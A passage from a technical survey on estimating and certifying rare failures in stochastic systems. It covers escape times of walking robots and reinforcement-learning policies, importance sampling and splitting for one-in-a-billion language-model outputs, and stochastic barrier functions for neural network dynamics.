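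The times calculated from the formula are also meaningless above about $10^{14}$ steps, because $1-\lambda$ is then as small as the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

### What the mean first-passage time reveals

Byl and Tedrake found that the rimless wheel usually goes straight from a typical velocity to failure, and rarely slows almost to a stop first. But by their equation, a wheel rolling at exactly 1.21 radians per second fails only on an almost level step, 5.3 standard deviations from the mean slope, which would happen about once in 15 million steps. The wheel fails more than 20 times as often as that, so most failures probably begin with the wheel already rolling somewhat slower than usual. As with the clipped unit, two moderate disturbances in a row are more likely than a single extreme one.

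They also studied the compass gait, a model with two straight legs joined at the hip, on a slope that averaged 4° with a standard deviation of 0.5°. One version took about 180,000 steps before falling, while another, with its mass distributed differently, took about 20. Both have a stable gait on a constant slope, so only the calculation with noise shows how much they differ.

Benallegue, Laumond and Berthoz (2020), in *On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics*, compared two simulated walkers, both with human proportions. On ground whose slope varied by 0.01 radians, the walker with a rigid neck took 23 steps on average before falling, while the one that kept its head upright took several million. Benallegue and colleagues prefer to describe the benefit as the ability to walk equally far on rougher ground, which seems sensible because escape times are so sensitive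 to noise.

How long a robot walks before falling depends as much on its controller as on its body. Byl and Tedrake gave the compass gait walker a hip motor and a push-off at each step, then used dynamic programming to choose the best angle between the legs. When the height of each step varied with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the walker averaged 76 steps before falling if its controller used only the statistics of the terrain, and 12,000 if the controller also used the height of the next step.

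### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

A mesh can also test a learned neural-network policy. In *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, Talele and Byl (2019) trained two policies for a simulated two-legged robot with a torso, two thighs and two shins. They trained one without disturbances and the other with random pushes to the robot.

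A regular grid was impractical because the robot's state has 13 components at the moment its left foot lands. Talele and Byl instead grow the mesh from a single starting state, so it covers only states the robot can reach. They simulate one two-step gait cycle for every possible push. If the resulting state is farther than a threshold distance from all existing mesh points, they add it to the mesh. Otherwise, they replace it with the nearest existing point. The procedure ends when no new points appear.

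In the main comparison, the robot had a 60% chance of receiving one of four possible pushes in each cycle. The policy trained without pushes fell after 32 cycles on average, while the policy trained with them fell after 10,467. The second policy's mesh had only 857 states. Building it required simulating each state with each of the four pushes and with none, or about 4,300 cycles in total, which is fewer than a direct simulation needs on average to reach one fall.

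Once the mesh exists, changing the probabilities of the pushes requires no new simulations. Talele and Byl used this to study combinations of pushes on a second mesh. The calculated time to a fall was infinite with forward pushes of 600 newtons in 40% of cycles, and also with backward pushes of the same size and frequency. But when half of the pushes went each way, the robot fell after about 32,000 cycles, a danger that testing each disturbance separately would have missed.

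The mean escape time also depended on when in the cycle pushes occurred. With a 2% chance per cycle of a push drawn from 20 types, it was about 4,900 cycles. Excluding pushes in the first 0.1 seconds of the cycle raised it to 958,000 cycles.

Even without pushes, the trained robots' steps varied chaotically within a bounded region rather than settling into a regular gait. The method still works unmodified because it requires only the transition probabilities, not a fixed point or cycle.

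### Fewer simulations per state

Filling the matrix takes a lot of computation if each state needs thousands of random simulations. Er and Ankaralı (2022), in *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Legged Locomotion Using Unscented Transformation*, reduce the number with the unscented transformation, which picks a few noise values whose mean and variance match those of the real noise. They simulate one step with each value, fit a Gaussian to the outcomes, and use it to fill one row of the matrix.

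They tested this on a one-legged hopper whose state is its height at the top of each jump, divided into 220 intervals. Converting their eigenvalues to mean times gives the following.

| Method | Simulated jumps | $\lambda$ | Mean jumps to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic sampling | 6.6 million | 0.9917 | 120 |
| Random sampling | 330,000 | 0.9916 | 119 |
| Unscented transformation | 660 | 0.9877 | 81 |
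| Linear approximation | 440 | 0.9877 | 81 |

The unscented transformation needs 10,000 times fewer simulations than systematic sampling, but the mean escape time it gives is a third too short. The two methods' eigenvalues differ by only 0.4%, so comparing eigenvalues instead of times can be misleading. A linear approximation does equally well with even fewer simulations, though Er and Ankaralı expect it to do worse in strongly nonlinear systems.

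They then applied the method to a five-link robot with ten state variables. They kept only the angular velocity of the body, the most informative variable in a principal component analysis, and divided it into 115 intervals. They ran 41 simulations per interval, so the matrix required 4,715 in total instead of 1.15 million.

These shortcuts are useful for comparing controllers that fall fairly often, but they are risky when falls are rare. A fitted Gaussian matches the mean and variance of the next state but may not match its tails, and the clipped unit's escape time depended on the tails. Dropping nine of the ten variables is also risky because a robot with an ordinary body velocity may still have a badly placed leg.

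### Success rates since 2025

Recent studies of legged robots seem to rely mostly on measures other than escape time. *STATE-NAV* (2025), which plans routes for a two-legged robot on rough terrain, reports the share of trials that reach the goal and the average instability. In its most difficult test, the proposed planner had the highest success rate even though two of the three alternatives had lower average instability. An average over a whole route may be a poor measure of the rare moments that end it.

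Some measures leave out failures. Apart from the success rate, every measure in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) is calculated only for robots that complete the terrain. In the experiments of *Anticipatory Gait Switching for Quadrupeds via Look-Ahead MDP Planning* (2026), an operator stopped any trial in which the robot tripped or got stuck, and restarted it until the robot completed the course. The study uses a Markov decision process to choose gaits and reports indirect signs of risk, such as body roll, but these signs don't give a time to failure.

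A success rate can be converted into a mean first-passage time if the risk of falling is the same at every step. For example, 95% success on a course of 200 steps corresponds to a mean of about 3,900 steps between falls. Twenty successes in 20 attempts would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a mean as low as about 1,300 steps.

### False escapes and hidden ones

Byl and Tedrake's mesh adds some noise to the system because they divide a probability between two mesh points. If the points are a distance $\delta$ apart, the added variance is $\delta^2/6$ on average. For the clipped unit with $w=1.5$ and $\sigma=0.15$, a spacing of 0.1 increases the total noise variance by 7%. By the formula for the unit's escape rate, this reduces the mean escape time from 3.0 million steps to about 1.2 million. A spacing of 0.02 reduces the error in the escape time to about 4%.

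Byl and Tedrake expect this effect to make their times too short, which would make the estimates conservative. They also checked a compass gait on a constant slope and found $\lambda=1$ to within rounding error, as it should be. This check gives only limited evidence about rough ground, because interpolation moves a state by at most one cell. Noise this small may be unable to cause a fall alone, but it can still make falls more frequent when combined with the effects of the terrain.

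Replacing a state with its nearest mesh point can have the opposite effect and hide an escape. Suppose the clipped unit receives kicks of −0.4, 0 or +0.4, and we build its mesh using Talele and Byl's procedure with a threshold of 0.15. From the attractor at 1, the kicks lead to 0.6, 1 and 1.4. From 0.6, they lead to 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3, which the procedure replaces with 0.6, 1 and 1.4 because each is within 0.15 of an existing point. From 1.4, the unit reaches the same three points. The mesh is then complete, and because no transition leads out of these points, the computed escape time is infinite.

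The real unit can escape after five downward kicks in a row, which take it through 0.6, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.125 to −0.21, on the other side of the boundary. If one kick in ten is downward, such a run occurs about once in 100,000 steps. The escape does not appear in the mesh because rounding 0.5 up to 0.6 cancels the progress made by the second kick. It would appear with a threshold of 0.08. An infinite escape time computed on a mesh, like those Talele and Byl report for pushes in one direction, therefore does not prove safety unless the result holds on finer meshes, and even then it covers only the pushes in the list. Interval Markov models account for the discretisation error by replacing each transition probability with a range.

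### How many dimensions a mesh can cover

A regular grid with ten values per variable needs $10^d$ points for $d$ variables. Berger and colleagues' Gaussian version of Dreamer has 230 state components, so its grid would need $10^{230}$ points, more than any computer could store. The size of a mesh grown from reachable states depends instead on the dimension $n$ of the reachable set. The number of points grows roughly as $\delta^{-n}$ as the spacing $\delta$ shrinks.

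Talele and Byl estimated $n$ by building meshes with three different thresholds. The state has 13 components, but $n$ was about 4.2 for the policy trained without pushes and 3.25 for the other. The second estimate is rough, since neighbouring thresholds give values from 2.6 to 3.8. A low dimension greatly reduces the computation needed, because halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by about 19 when $n$ is 4.2 but by about 1,000 when $n$ is 10.

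The reachable set stays small if there are few kinds of disturbance and the controller quickly cancels most of their effects. *Explicitly Encouraging Low Fractional Dimensional Trajectories Via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) changes the training reward to favour policies that keep this set small. Gillen and Byl (2020), in *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found that such policies also had much smaller meshes when disturbances acted on the robot, so training can make a policy easier to check. The mesh method would also suit the two-variable networks of Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues, or the clipped unit with a slow bias.

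The method is less promising for an ordinary RSSM. Thirty Gaussian variables can push the state in 30 independent directions at every step. Unless the network cancels most of these differences, halving the mesh spacing could multiply the number of points by $2^{30}$, or about a billion. With 32 categorical variables of 32 classes each, there are about $10^{48}$ possible draws from a single state, compared with five or 21 for the biped. A small sample of these draws would probably miss the rare ones that cause jumps.

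Measuring the dimension is still worthwhile before giving up on a particular model. One can collect states from many rollouts and count the mesh points needed at several thresholds. Some of the states should be near the basin boundary, because the escape route may have more dimensions than the attractor, as it did in the network of Ceni and colleagues.

Byl and Tedrake also suggest a method that needs no mesh. If a walker earns one point per step until it falls, its expected total score is the mean first-passage time, which reinforcement-learning methods can estimate with a neural network. The score must not discount later steps. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Byl and Tedrake used when optimising their controller, a walker that never falls scores 10 and one that falls after 100 steps scores 9.9997. Even without a discount, the network's training data must include some falls, and at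 one fall in 3.0 million steps there would be almost none unless the simulation made them more common.

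## Rare outputs of a language model: estimating one-in-a-billion trajectories by sampling

A language model generates text by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a distribution that depends on the text so far. A world model produces a rollout in the same way, with draws of $z_t$ in place of tokens. Methods that need only the step-by-step probabilities therefore work for both, without a mesh or a search for attractors. Researchers have tested such methods on language models against independently calculated probabilities of a few in a billion.

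### The cost of counting

If an event has probability $p$ per rollout, estimating $p$ to 10% accuracy requires about 100 occurrences, as with waiting times, and so about $N=100/p$ rollouts. A 15-step rollout of the clipped unit contains a jump with probability about $5\times10^{-6}$, so estimating that probability would take about 20 million rollouts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at about 100 billion for an event with probability $10^{-9}$.

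Estimating the probability $p$ to within a factor of ten takes fewer rollouts, but still about $3/p$, because even with that many there is a 5% chance ($e^{-3}$) of seeing no event.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws rollouts from a different distribution, the proposal, under which the event is common, and then corrects for the change. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of a whole rollout $y$ under the original model, $q(y)$ its probability under the proposal, and $E$ the set of rollouts that contain the event. Multiplying and dividing by $q(y)$ gives

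$$P(E)=\sum_{y\in E}p(y)=\sum_{y\in E}q(y)\,w(y),\qquad w(y)=\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} .$$

One therefore samples rollouts from the proposal and averages their weights, using $w(y)$ for rollouts in $E$ and zero for all others. If the proposal makes a rollout in $E$ 1,000 times as likely, its weight is 1/1,000. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every rollout in $E$ that the original model can.

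For a model with Gaussian noise, the simplest proposal adds a fixed push $m_t$ to the noise at each step. The weight is then

$$w=\exp\Big(-\sum_t m_t\cdot u_t+\tfrac12\sum_t|m_t|^2\Big),$$

where $u_t$ is the pushed noise. A path search like the one described for the RSSM supplies a natural push, the noise values along the cheapest path.

The clipped unit has a probability of $3.4\times10^{-7}$ of making an escape that begins at one given step. Estimating this probability with a 10% error takes about 290 million rollouts by plain simulation. With the push along the minimum-action path, about half of the rollouts cross the boundary, and 560 are enough for the same error.

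### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal produces only rollouts that contain the event, in the same proportions as the original model does. Let $h(s)$ be the probability that the event still happens from state $s$. For a jump to another attractor, this is the committor. The ideal proposal moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

$$q^*(s'\mid s)=p(s'\mid s)\,\frac{h(s')}{h(s)} ,$$

which favours each next state in proportion to the chance of a jump from there. Mathematicians call this Doob's transform. When the steps of a rollout are multiplied together, the intermediate values of $h$ cancel and every rollout has the same weight, $h(s_0)$. A single rollout would give the exact answer. But $h(s_0)$ is the very probability we want, so anyone able to build this proposal would not need it.

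The push along the minimum-action path approximates the ideal proposal when noise is weak. On the positive side of the boundary, the clipped unit's committor is then roughly proportional to $e^{-(w^2-1)x^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $w$ is the unit's slope. Multiplying the Gaussian distribution of the next state by this factor moves its peak from $f(x)$ to $f(x)/w^2$. Starting from 1, the peaks are at 0.444, 0.296 and 0.198, which match the minimum-action path exactly. The ideal proposal also depends on the rollout's current state, whereas a fixed push applies the same kicks to every rollout.

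### Two ways out

A fixed push fails badly when there is a second escape route. Suppose a model contains two independent clipped units and is unsafe if either flips. For escapes that begin at a given step, the true probability is $6.8\times10^{-7}$. If we push only the first unit, 1,000 rollouts give an estimate of about $3.4\times10^{-7}$, half the true value, with an apparent standard error of 7.5%. We cannot detect the error from the sample. Repeating the calculation would almost certainly give about the same answer, because the chance that the second unit flips in any of the 1,000 rollouts is 0.03%.

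The estimator is still unbiased. The missing half comes from rollouts in which the second unit flips and the first does not, despite being pushed. The proposal almost never produces these rollouts, but their weights of around 200,000 make the estimator's true variance about 27 billion times that of plain simulation.

The remedy is to toss a coin before each rollout to decide which unit to push, and to calculate the weight from the average of the two proposals' probabilities. About 560 rollouts are then enough again, but this only works for escape routes that someone has already found.

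Even a single unit has several escape routes, because in a 15-step rollout the escape can begin at any of about a dozen steps. If the push always started at the first step, the estimate would typically include only about a tenth of the total probability. Choosing the starting step at random, and averaging over all the possible starting steps when computing the weights, fixes this and takes roughly 600 rollouts instead of 20 million.

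A common check on importance sampling is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which falls when a few weights dominate. It cannot detect a route that the sample missed, because it uses only the sampled weights. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a proposal concentrated on one side of an event region. Most batches of samples missed the other side and severely underestimated how uneven the weights were.

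### Splitting and the measure of progress

Splitting leaves the noise distribution unchanged. One chooses a measure of progress toward the event and a series of levels, runs a batch of rollouts, and copies those that reach the first level. The copies continue with fresh noise toward the second level, and so on. The estimate is the product of the fractions that succeed at each stage. Suppose an event has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and six levels each have a success rate of one in ten. If the stages are independent, getting the error down to 10% takes about 5,400 rollouts per stage, or about 32,000 partial rollouts in total. Plain simulation would need 100 million full rollouts for the same error.

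The method depends on a good measure of progress. For the clipped unit, the position $x$ is a poor one. A draw from the attractor falls below 0.8 about 9% of the time, but 0.8 is still on the flat part of the clip function, so a unit there is no closer to escaping than one at 1, and copying it does not help. The ideal measure is the committor, the probability that a trajectory starting from a given state reaches the other attractor before it returns to the first.

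He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pharos*, give the example of a sodium and a chloride ion separating in water. The distance between the ions does not fully determine how likely they are to separate, though it seems a natural measure of progress. In two configurations with the ions about 0.35 nanometres apart, the probability of separating before coming back into contact was 0.79 in the one where three water molecules bridged the ions and 0.02 in the one where none did.

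Pharos trains a neural network to estimate the committor $q$ and uses the estimate to push the simulation, with

$$u^*=\sigma^{\top}\nabla\log q ,$$

the continuous-time version of the ideal push. The pushed trajectories reach the transition region more often and provide data for a better estimate, and the cycle repeats. For Trp-cage, a small protein, Pharos needed 17 to 36 times less simulation than an earlier method that learned the committor from unpushed trajectories.

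The learned committor can also define the levels for transition interface sampling, a method related to splitting. For six salts whose dissociation rates differ by up to a factor of 65, the median error in the calculated rate was within 10%, even for salts containing an ion absent from the training data. The reference rates came from long ordinary simulations, so these transitions were common enough to observe directly. For a slower process, the unbinding of a small molecule from a larger host, the preliminary rates agree with published computational estimates only to within an order of magnitude.

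### Turning a language model into its own proposal

A language model has no obvious direction in which to push its noise, because each token is drawn from a list of tens of thousands, with probabilities that depend on all the preceding text. Yang and colleagues use a slightly altered copy of the model as the proposal distribution. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains small additional weight matrices until the copy produces the rare event often.

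The training has to balance two aims. If the copy produces the event with probability $r$, the variance of each sample, relative to the square of the true probability, is

$$\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r} .$$

The first term is large if the event is still rare in the copy. The second is large if the relative frequencies of different versions of the event in the copy differ greatly from those in the original model, and $\chi^2$ measures this difference. For the clipped unit with a single push, the terms are about 1 and 4.6.

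Training makes the event common by raising the probability of something associated with it. If the event is the appearance of a particular token, training raises that token's log-probability, averaged over positions, which provides a gradient even if the token never appears. A penalty keeps the copy's next-token probabilities close to the original's. Penalising $\chi^2$ directly worked poorly because its largest contributions come from texts that the copy seldom writes. Yang and colleagues therefore use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over texts that the copy writes. They strengthen the penalty when the effective sample size falls below a target and weaken it when the sample size rises above that target.

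Most of the tests estimated the probability that a given token appears in the 10, 30 or 50 tokens after the prompt "Once upon a time". This event is artificial, but its probability can be calculated accurately. For each ordinary rollout, one adds up the model's probability of drawing the token at every position until it first appears. Each rollout then contributes a small positive number to the estimate, whereas counting appearances of the token would nearly always give zero. With about a million rollouts, this method gave a reference probability of $3.97\times10^{-9}$ for one token, with a standard error of 0.74%.

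The tests covered 319 events and two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The main measure was the number of rollouts needed for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference. The averages below are for single-token events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$.

| Model and text length | Plain simulation | Iterative Unalignment |
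|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 87 million | 349 |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 92 million | 1,103 |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 135 million | 1,445 |

These figures leave out training, which uses another 38,400 rollouts per event. On GPT-2 Small with 10 tokens, training takes as long as about 46,000 plain rollouts. With training included, the method still used about 950 to 1,750 times less compute than plain simulation for the GPT-2 events in the table. For events more likely than about one in 15,000, plain simulation needs less compute to reach this level of accuracy.

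With only 128 rollouts after training, the method's 95th-percentile error was 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 15, for GPT-2 events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$. That accuracy is enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion one, but not to compare two similar models.

Events that could happen in several ways were harder to estimate. For texts that had to contain "the", "was" and "connect" in that order, the method needed 2,090 times fewer rollouts than plain simulation, not counting training. When the three words could come in any order, it needed only 196 times fewer, although the event was about three times as common. Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the need to cover every order.

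Yang and colleagues also found that a standard measure of error can hide underestimation. For a token with a probability of about $10^{-10}$, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet this event showed the largest improvement in relative mean squared error. An estimate of zero has a squared relative error of only 1, while one that is ten times too high has an error of 81. A safety estimate should penalize underestimates more heavily, so they use the logarithm of the ratio between the estimate and the true probability instead.

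All these tests used a training signal closely tied to the event. A world model with a differentiable failure classifier would have a similar signal, but the estimates would be less accurate if the classifier missed some kinds of accident. Yang and colleagues trained a proposal for one token, then tested it on events that other tokens could also satisfy. The error grew as they added alternative tokens.

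### Sampling whole texts by editing them

Transition path sampling, which chemists developed for molecular trajectories, does not train a proposal. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, apply it to TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. Starting from a complete text, the method cuts it at a random token, lets the model write a new ending, and either accepts or rejects the result. The rule favours texts with a high or low value of some score $\phi$, so that after many edits each text appears with probability proportional to

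$$e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}\,p(y).$$

If the texts have a fixed length, the model's probabilities cancel in the acceptance rule. The method accepts a new text with probability $\min(1, e^{-\lambda(\phi_{\rm new}-\phi_{\rm old})})$, where $\phi$ is a text's score, so it needs only finished texts and their scores. Increasing the magnitude of $\lambda$ in stages moves the samples further into the tail. A statistical method called MBAR then combines the samples from all stages and removes the bias that $\lambda$ introduced.

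One of the scores was a readability index, which estimates the reading age that a text requires. With about 400 million generated tokens each, path sampling measured probability densities orders of magnitude lower than plain simulation could. Doubling the number of edits changed some estimates in the extreme tail by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues think the estimates there are probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

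Many of the extreme texts were repetitive. In one, a character's name turned into the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. Once such repetition had started, the model gave it a high probability. This resembles a jump between attractors, in which an unlikely start takes the text into a self-sustaining loop.

Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on five single-token events, giving path sampling 1.38 times the computing time.

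| Reference probability | Iterative Unalignment | Path sampling |
|---|---|---|
| $6.2\times10^{-4}$ | $6.2\times10^{-4}$ | $6.0\times10^{-4}$ |
| $1.1\times10^{-5}$ | $7.5\times10^{-6}$ | $7.4\times10^{-6}$ |
| $1.8\times10^{-6}$ | $2.4\times10^{-6}$ | 0 |
| $1.2\times10^{-7}$ | $9.4\times10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| $1.4\times10^{-8}$ | $1.3\times10^{-8}$ | 0 |

They blame the zeros on the method's local edits, which can miss isolated versions of an event even when the usual convergence check looks fine. But the comparison may be unfair to path sampling, because they did not tune $\lambda$ for each event. In the two cases where path sampling found the token, it had made the token only 1.7 and 5.8 times as common as in ordinary text. With a stronger bias, it might have found the others.

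### A walking robot and a heatwave

The same estimators work when the randomness comes from the environment. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, fails on uneven ground. Its "criticality world model" is a small network that scores the risk of future failure but generates no trajectories, so it is not a world model in the sense used elsewhere in these sections.

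At each step, the simulation can choose among 10,000 bumps and hollows. The proposal favours those with high risk scores, and the weight of a rollout is the product of the probability ratios at each step. About 120,000 rollouts gave an estimated failure rate of $3.58\times10^{-4}$ for the original walking policy. At least 681 of them ended in failure, compared with about 43 expected under plain sampling. The rate fell to $1.47\times10^{-4}$ after further training on risky terrain, with the risk score used to determine when to switch from the old policy to the new one.

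The same network selected the training terrain, switched between the policies and chose the test terrain. If it misses some kind of fall, training may not address that fall and the test may rarely produce it. Adding a 1% share of uniformly chosen terrain to the proposal, as the researchers did when collecting data, keeps every bump possible but allows weights of up to 100 at a single step. Uneven weights can also leave a small sample with little information. In an experiment with a real robot arm, 50 weighted trials had an effective sample size of 12.4, and the 95% interval for the original policy's failure rate ran from 6% to 17%. The researchers say their results are not a safety certification.

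*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) combines importance sampling with a form of splitting. A diffusion model generates a sample by starting with pure noise and removing some of it at each step, usually with fresh random draws. The method predicts the finished sample from the current, noisy one and uses the prediction to approximate the probability that the event will occur. It then uses the gradient of the logarithm of this probability to push the sample toward the event. The method drops samples with low weights and copies those with high weights, and a further random step makes the copies differ.

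The method was tested on a learned climate emulator, where the task was to estimate the probability of an extremely hot and dry July in the Pacific Northwest. About ten million ordinary samples provided the reference values. For events with probabilities of $3.1\times10^{-3}$, $2.1\times10^{-4}$ and $1.4\times10^{-5}$, the average estimates were within 4% of the reference, and the method was 9, 47 and 1,413 times faster than plain simulation, respectively.

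The estimates are unbiased even when the steering is poor, but only for the emulator as it is run. The probability can still be wrong for the real climate because the emulator's dynamics are learned and its step size is finite. In a simpler test with a known answer, the error from the step size grew as the event became rarer.

### Why an estimate is not a proof

An unbiased estimator is correct on average over all the samples one might have drawn, including very rare ones with enormous weights. Any single estimate can still be far from the truth, and it may not err on the safe side. In the two-unit example, almost every estimate was too low.

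If $N$ independent rollouts of plain simulation contain no accident, we can say with 95% confidence that the probability of one is below about $3/N$, even if we know nothing about the possible routes. Importance sampling can give a similar guarantee if, say, a tenth of its rollouts come from the unaltered model. No weight can then exceed 10, and a missed route with probability $p$ appears in each rollout with probability at least $p/10$. But ruling out a missed route of probability $10^{-9}$ with 95% confidence would take 30 billion rollouts. Importance sampling is fast because it concentrates on routes already found, so it cannot quickly rule out others.

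For a language model, or a world model with categorical variables, sampling can prove a lower bound on the risk of unsafe sequences. Each sequence of draws has an exact probability under the original model, so the true risk is at least the sum of the probabilities of the distinct unsafe sequences found. A safety argument needs an upper bound, which must account for the sequences that nobody has sampled. The argument must also cover every state from which a rollout might start, whereas Yang and colleagues estimate each probability for one fixed prompt.

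## Neural network dynamics with a certified bound on unsafe trajectories

A stochastic barrier function gives a proven upper bound on the probability of an unsafe rollout, without sampling. It assigns each state a danger score. If the score starts low and can rise only slowly on average, few rollouts can reach a high score within a limited time. The bound covers every sequence of random draws and holds at the model's actual noise level.

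### Why the bound holds

Let $U$ be the unsafe set and let $B$ be a function of the state with these properties:

$$B(s)\ge 0 \ \text{ everywhere}, \qquad B(s)\ge 1 \ \text{ on } U, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[B(s_{t+1})\mid s_t=s\big]\le B(s)+c \ \text{ at every safe } s .$$

Now freeze each rollout at its first unsafe state, so that its score stops changing. The average score then rises by at most $c$ per step, and after $T$ steps it is at most $B(s_0)+cT$. Every rollout that became unsafe contributes at least 1 to this average, and no rollout contributes a negative amount. Therefore

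$$\Pr(\text{unsafe within } T \text{ steps}) \le B(s_0)+cT .$$

The last step is Markov's inequality. For example, if nobody in a town is in debt and the average savings are £10, at most 1% of residents can have £1,000 or more.

The conditions concern single steps, so checking them requires no long simulation. For a set of starting states, one replaces $B(s_0)$ with the largest value of $B$ on that set. The same argument gives a lower bound of $(1-B(s_0))/c$ on the mean first-passage time if every rollout eventually becomes unsafe. The hard part is finding a good $B$ and proving that the third condition holds at every safe state.

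### Certifying the single unit

If the clipped unit with $w=1.5$ and $\sigma=0.15$ starts at 1 and every state $x\le0$ is unsafe, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps is about $5\times10^{-6}$. This is slightly higher than the probability of being in an unsafe state at step 15, because it includes trajectories that enter the unsafe region but have left it by then.

A simple candidate is $B(x)=\min(1,e^{-7x})$, which is 1 on the unsafe set and 0.0009 at the start. Its expected increase in one step is largest from states far above 1, where $B$ is almost zero but the next state is a fresh draw around 1, giving an average $B$ of 0.0016. With $c=0.0016$ and $T=15$, the bound is 2.5%, which is valid but more than 4,000 times the true probability.

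A steeper exponential tightens the bound only up to a point. The function $\min(1,e^{-9x})$ gives a bound of 0.5%, while $\min(1,e^{-10x})$ gives a weaker bound of 13%. Around $x=0.13$, the steeper score rises so sharply after a downward kick that the unit's tendency to move back toward 1 no longer offsets the increase.

The theory of escape suggests a better candidate, twice the committor:

$$B(x)=2q(x)=2\,\Phi(-7.45\,x).$$

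The committor is 0.5 at the boundary, so $B$ is at least 1 on the unsafe set. On the steep part of the clip function, the average of $q$ after one step equals $q$ before it, so $B$ does not grow on average. On the flat part, the next state is drawn from around 1, where $q$ averages $k=3.4\times10^{-7}$, the escape rate found earlier. $B$ therefore grows by at most $2k$ per step on average, and the bound is $30k$, or about $1.0\times10^{-5}$, just under twice the true probability. The same certificate also gives a lower bound of 1.5 million steps on the mean first-passage time.

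The formula for $k$ only approximates the escape rate because it ignores paths that climb back above $1/w$. But it gives the growth limit exactly, because the barrier condition depends only on the next step.

| Barrier function | Largest average growth per step | Certified risk over 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| $\min(1,e^{-7x})$ | 0.0016 | 2.5% |
| $\min(1,e^{-9x})$ | 0.0003 | 0.5% |
| $\min(1,e^{-10x})$ | 0.0087 | 13% |
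| $2\Phi(-7x)$ | $1.4\times10^{-6}$ | $2.1\times10^{-5}$ |
| $2\Phi(-7.45x)$, twice the committor | $6.7\times10^{-7}$ | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ |
| $2\Phi(-8x)$ | 0.020 | 29% |

The last three rows show the effect of small errors in the estimated committor. A curve 6% too shallow doubles the certified risk, but one 7% too steep raises it to 29%, so it would be wise to make the estimate slightly too shallow. All three bounds are valid because the inequality proves them. Escape theory can therefore guide the choice of certificate even when the theory's approximations are unproven.

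### Barrier functions for neural networks

In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) applied this method to learned dynamics. Their models have the form $x_{t+1}=f(x_t)+v_t$, where $f$ is a trained feed-forward network that includes the controller and $v_t$ is Gaussian noise with the same covariance at every state. They reported that they knew of no earlier work on verifying such models to compare their results with.

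Mazouz and colleagues search for $B$ among polynomials that are sums of squared polynomials. These are never negative, and standard solvers can search for them efficiently. With Gaussian noise, the average of a polynomial score after one step is a polynomial in the noiseless next state, so each barrier condition requires some polynomial to be nonnegative. Because the network isn't a polynomial, they divide the safe set into regions and enclose the network between two linear functions in each region. The proof then covers every function between the two.

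They trained ten networks on simulated control tasks and used polynomials of degree four. These are the results for six of the networks. All use the finest division into regions except the first, for which 120 regions were enough.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers × units | Regions | Certified safety | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 120 | 0.995 | 0.1 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 1,920 | 0.492 | 6 |
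| Cart and pole | 4 | 1 × 128 | 3,840 | 0.599 | 225 |
| Wheeled robot | 4 | 2 × 256 | 4,800 | 0.384 | 401 |
| Wheeled robot | 5 | 1 × 512 | 1,728 | 0 | 171 |
| Two-link arm | 6 | 1 × 512 | 288 | 0.088 | 26 |

A certified safety of 0 means that the method proved nothing, and the robot may still be safe. Deeper networks get weaker certificates because the linear functions enclose them less tightly. Using more regions strengthens the certificate but takes longer to compute. For the cart and pole, going from 960 regions to 3,840 raised the certified safety from 0.375 to 0.599 and took almost 13 times as long.

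The published numbers seem to cover only one step. In every row of the table, the growth per step and the certified safety add up to at most one, and several growth values are above 0.5. By the formula of Mazouz and colleagues, two steps at those values would reduce the certified safety to zero. The smallest growth without extra control, 0.005 for the first pendulum, would allow a risk of 7.5% over 15 steps. The growth for the cart and pole is 0.385, which makes the bound meaningless after three steps.

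When the certified safety is too low, Mazouz and colleagues add a corrective control input in the regions where the score grows too fast. With the linear enclosures, this raised the certified safety to at least 0.95 for all but two of the combinations of network and region count that needed correction. The pendulum network with two hidden layers needed it in every region when there were 120 regions, but in only 24% of them when there were 480. To justify how they choose the correction, they assume that a sum of squares is convex. This is false in general, since $(x^2-1)^2$ has two separate minima. The certificate is still valid provided that the growth condition is rechecked with the correction in place, which their algorithm does.

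Low-degree polynomials also fit rare escapes poorly. Twice the committor of the clipped unit falls from 1 at the boundary to about $10^{-13}$ at the attractor and is nearly flat on either side, and a polynomial of degree four cannot fit that shape. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) uses a neural network for $B$ instead. It computes guaranteed limits on the network's output over each region, checks the barrier conditions with linear programming, and uses the same limits in training so that the network learns to satisfy those conditions. A network can represent a much sharper score, and its training could start from an estimated committor.

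### Interval and set-valued Markov models

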